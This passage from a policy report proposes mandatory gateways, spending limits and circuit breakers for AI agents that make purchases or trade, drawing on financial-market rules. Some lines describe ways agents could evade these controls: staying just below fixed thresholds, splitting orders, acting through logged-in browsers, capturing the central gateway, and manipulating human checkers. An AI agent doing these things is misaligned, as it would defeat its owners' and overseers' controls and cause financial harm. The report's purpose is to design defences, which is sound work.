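The table shows how different limits would work if the orders arrive evenly. In the last two rows, five gateways also share them equally.

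| Limit | Time to stop all orders | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per agent | 10 seconds | $400,000 |
| $50,000 per owner, at one gateway | 1.25 seconds | $50,000 |
| $50,000 per owner, at each of five gateways | 6.25 seconds | $250,000 |
| $10,000 per owner, at each of five gateways | 1.25 seconds | $50,000 |

Limits on individual agents would hold the wholesaler's total to $50,000 only if each were set at $250, and then no agent could place a $400 order. The total allowed also grows with the number of agents. With 300 agents, the $2,000 limit per agent would allow $600,000, while the owner's limit would still cap the total at $50,000. An owner can add agents in minutes, so a mandatory rule should require a limit per owner and treat limits per agent as optional.

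If the limit is split five ways, one gateway may refuse orders while the others have not used up their shares, as can happen when a broker's limit is split between venues. The gateways could instead share a running total. If updates on the others' orders reached each gateway a second late, up to $40,000 more could get through, which is still far less than $250,000.

If the same bad update reached 10,000 owners of this size, each could spend up to its $50,000 limit, for a total of $500 million, even with every gateway working as the rule required.

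### Proposals for compulsory limits

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed circuit breakers for failures that spread across many owners' agents. The breakers would trip on signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would escalate in steps, from higher transaction costs or rate limits for the fastest agents to a pause of all nonessential activity. Normal operation would resume only after investigators had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

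These circuit breakers are one part of a design for a closed market in which agents trade with one another. Agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check payments and messages before they affected anything outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable only if agents can affect the real world, and that every connection is also a way for harm to escape. They had large future networks of agents in mind and say that many of the measures still need development. The paper reports no test of the circuit breakers, so the case for them rests on argument and on the experience of stock exchanges.

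*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) calls for a smaller mandatory baseline. Every agent on a hosting platform would need a log that nobody can alter and a way to pass problems to a person. Stricter requirements would be optional for regulated industries. The proposal draws on one platform, Agentverse. The baseline would help investigators, but it would not stop the wholesaler's agents in time. If a person answered the alert after one minute, the agents would already have spent $2.4 million.

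Other proposals build on the market access rule. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a paper on agents that trade options, argues that losses should be limited at the order stage, which brokers control. It would let agents open only positions with a fixed maximum loss. For example, an agent that sells an option to buy shares at $100 can lose without limit if the price rises. If it also buys an option at $110, it can lose at most $10 a share, or $1,000 on a contract, minus what it earned from the trade. The paper also proposes limits on position size, loss per trade and loss per day, enforced by ordinary code between the model and the broker. The market access rule has no explicit daily loss limit, so a daily limit would fill a gap for agents that buy and sell the same shares all day.

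FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, argues in *AI in Trading* (2026) that attempts to explain a complex model's internal decisions will run into practical limits. It says firms should therefore concentrate on monitoring the model's outputs and on independent controls that match the risk. This supports the use of gateways, which can check an order without an explanation of why the agent placed it. FMSB also says that existing controls manage many of the risks, although some could fail to keep up with the scale or novelty of an AI system. Zhu and Cai's *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) similarly calls for controls in proportion to a system's authority to trade.

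### Actions that avoid the gateway

An agent can often act without using a company's official interface for software. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes agents that work inside a user's account, where they read pages, fill in forms and complete multistep tasks on the user's behalf. To an online shop, this activity can look like the customer's own. A gateway on the shop's official interface would not check any of it.

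The most reliable approach is for only the gateway to hold the card details and passwords, as in the dental practice. This fails if the owner leaves the agent alone with a browser that is already logged in. Shops could also refuse orders from agents that do not use a registered gateway, but they would first have to detect those agents. *Delegation Rights* adds that users and agent companies may object to a blanket ban on automation because it would block useful work.

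Keeping every password in one place creates a new danger. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic* calls such a gateway a high-value target and says its security must match the most sensitive work that passes through it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture the central system and disable its checks or use them for their own ends. In the fleet example, one gateway limits the wholesaler's total bets, but a break-in at that gateway exposes everything. Five gateways with a shared total might be a reasonable compromise, although the shared total would itself need protection.

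None of this would reliably hold back agents as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

### Who has money at stake

According to FINRA's *Market Access*, the market access rule aims to protect the broker's own finances, other market participants and the stability of the financial system. The broker has a selfish reason to pursue at least the first aim. Four parties could have a similar duty for agents, but none has both the broker's knowledge and the broker's exposure to loss.

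| Party | What it can check | What it loses if an agent runs away |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's developer | How the agent behaves in tests | Customers and reputation, unless it is liable |
| Owner | Whether the purchase was wanted | The money |
| Gateway's operator | Everything that passes through the gateway | Little, unless it guarantees payments |
| Shop or platform | Only the requests it receives | Returns and disputes, set against extra sales |

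Companies currently push responsibility toward the agent's owner. Adoni (2026) reports in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* that Robinhood told Finance Magnates customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what they do. Adoni thinks regulators are unlikely to place all the blame on the customer. In *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), FinRegLab had already called for clearer rules on who must fix errors in agents' purchases, since the question affects shoppers, shops, financial firms and developers.

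The gateway's operator is the closest match to the broker because it sees the total and can refuse an order. But without money at stake, it would compete for customers by offering loose limits. A fair division might have the owner bear losses up to the limit, since the owner chose it, and the operator bear any losses above it that the gateway failed to block. Both sides could work out the amounts from the gateway's records without arguing about what the agent intended.

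Tomašev and colleagues suggest two tools that could support this. An agent would deposit a bond before taking on high-risk tasks and lose it if an overseer found malice or negligence, and insurers would charge more for riskier agents. If operators posted the bonds, fully covering 10,000 owners with $50,000 limits would require $500 million. Insurance would be cheaper because the owners would rarely all fail at once, although a shared software update might cause them to.

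A legal duty with penalties may not be enough. Kolt (2026), a law review article on agency law, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at great speed and scale. Knight's failure to connect its limits, despite a strong incentive to do so, fits this argument. This is a reason to require specific tests of the gateway instead of relying on the threat of a fine.

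### Limits that are too high, and agents that stay just below them

If a law left the limits entirely to owners and operators, many would set them too high to ever interfere with business. FINRA still finds brokers doing this every year. A $5 million limit would let the wholesaler's agents run for 125 seconds, 100 times as long as the $50,000 limit would.

A regulator cannot know the right limit for every business, but it could compare each limit with past use. If the wholesaler's busiest normal day cost $30,000, a $50,000 limit is about 1.7 times that and a $5 million limit is about 167 times. An examiner could calculate this ratio from the gateway's records and ask for an explanation if it exceeded some value, such as ten. The ratio would need regular updates, since *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic* reports that budget limits must be continually adjusted to real use.

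An agent could also split a large purchase into orders that are each under the per-order limit. The gateway can prevent this by limiting each owner's total spending, provided the total does not reset all at once. With a $1,000 limit per calendar week, the agent could spend $1,000 just before midnight on Sunday and another $1,000 just after. Limiting total spending over the previous seven days avoids this.

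Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn fixed thresholds and stay just below them, for example by slowing a burst of transactions to avoid tripping a circuit breaker. They recommend triggers that change and are hidden from participants, as in a financial audit. But if a hidden trigger caused a refusal, an honest owner could not tell what to fix. An operator could publish the spending limits and keep only the triggers for investigations secret.

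A gateway that caps an agent's weekly spending limits how much the owner can lose before noticing, but the owner still has to check the bills. An agent that wastes $999 every week under a $1,000 limit costs its owner about $52,000 a year.

### Many owners at once

The $500 million example is the hardest case for a rule that applies to each owner separately. If all 10,000 owners' agents failed at once, they would reach their limits in 1.25 seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. If the failures were spread evenly over an hour, the agents would spend about $8.3 million a minute, and a monitor that paused them after five minutes would limit the total to around $42 million.

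Such a monitor would need data from multiple gateways, which the agents' developer or a card network might be able to get. The developer could also prevent much of the damage by sending each update to 1% of owners first, which would cap the loss from a fault found at that stage at $5 million. A rule requiring staged updates would prevent more of the damage than any change to the limits, and it would apply to a company that the market access rule does not cover.

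The Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) lists reliance on a few providers, correlated models and common data sources as structural weaknesses of markets in *AI in capital markets*. Li suggests that the SEC and the exchanges use their surveillance data to look for unrelated firms whose systems trade in the same direction at the same time. A designated body could then restrict trading even if no firm had exceeded its own limit.

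Critics reply that collective safeguards can make things worse. The law firm Sidley (2024) warned that if many firms' protective controls trigger at once, the market may suddenly run out of firms willing to trade. Li makes a similar point about cancelling all orders and would start with milder steps, such as lower message rates, smaller orders or a pause on new risk. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, freezing the agents' orders helped, but those agents were mostly sellers. Freezing the firms that offer to buy would have the opposite effect.

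Outside finance, a general pause could also stop a pharmacy's agent from ordering medicine. Tomašev and colleagues would pause only nonessential activity. Somebody would have to decide beforehand which agents are essential, and many owners would have reason to claim that theirs are.

### The cost and delay of checking everything

A gateway will refuse some legitimate actions, and more of them as the number of agents grows. If it wrongly refuses 0.5% of orders and the dental practice places 20 a week, the practice will have one wrong refusal about every ten weeks. If the wholesaler's 200 agents each place one order a minute for eight hours, they will have 480 a day. The wholesaler would need either staff to review them or looser filters. Li argues that duties should grow with a system's volume, freedom of action and potential for harm. That approach would spare the practice some paperwork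 but would not help the wholesaler.

Safer agents may also lose customers. Thorough checks cost money and time, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents without them would win on price. They propose safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, makes the same trade-off explicit in a model of how organizations adopt rules:

fitness of a set of rules = benefit from better cooperation − cost of running the rules

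The cost includes monitoring, enforcement, coordination and updates. Organizations in the model drop rules that cost them more than they gain, even if the rules work. A legal requirement changes this because competitors have to pay too, as Wedbush argued about brokers' filters in 2010. Voluntary adoption has been slow even at regulated firms. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

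Gateway operators could spread the cost over many customers. The SEC estimated that an average broker would spend about $82,000 a year on technology, legal work and compliance, which would be around $8 each for an operator with 10,000 customers. Wedbush expected to spend $2 million or more on technology alone, which would be $200 or more each. Brokers' costs are only a loose guide, because an agent gateway would need to check emails and files as well as orders. Most businesses could afford even the higher figure, but some people who want an agent to buy groceries could not.

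The delay from automatic checks would rarely matter. eBay's researchers measured 3.8 milliseconds per check, which would add about two seconds to a task with 500 actions. Scanning long emails for private data could take longer, and *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic* says the delay depends on which checks an organization turns on.

When the wholesaler's agents malfunction, they place 100 orders a second, too many for any person to review. *The Missing Layer* allows 60 seconds for confirming a payment, and a single agent would place 30 orders in that time. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check them. A mandatory gateway would therefore have to refuse most bad actions automatically and ask the owner only about rare, expensive or irreversible ones.
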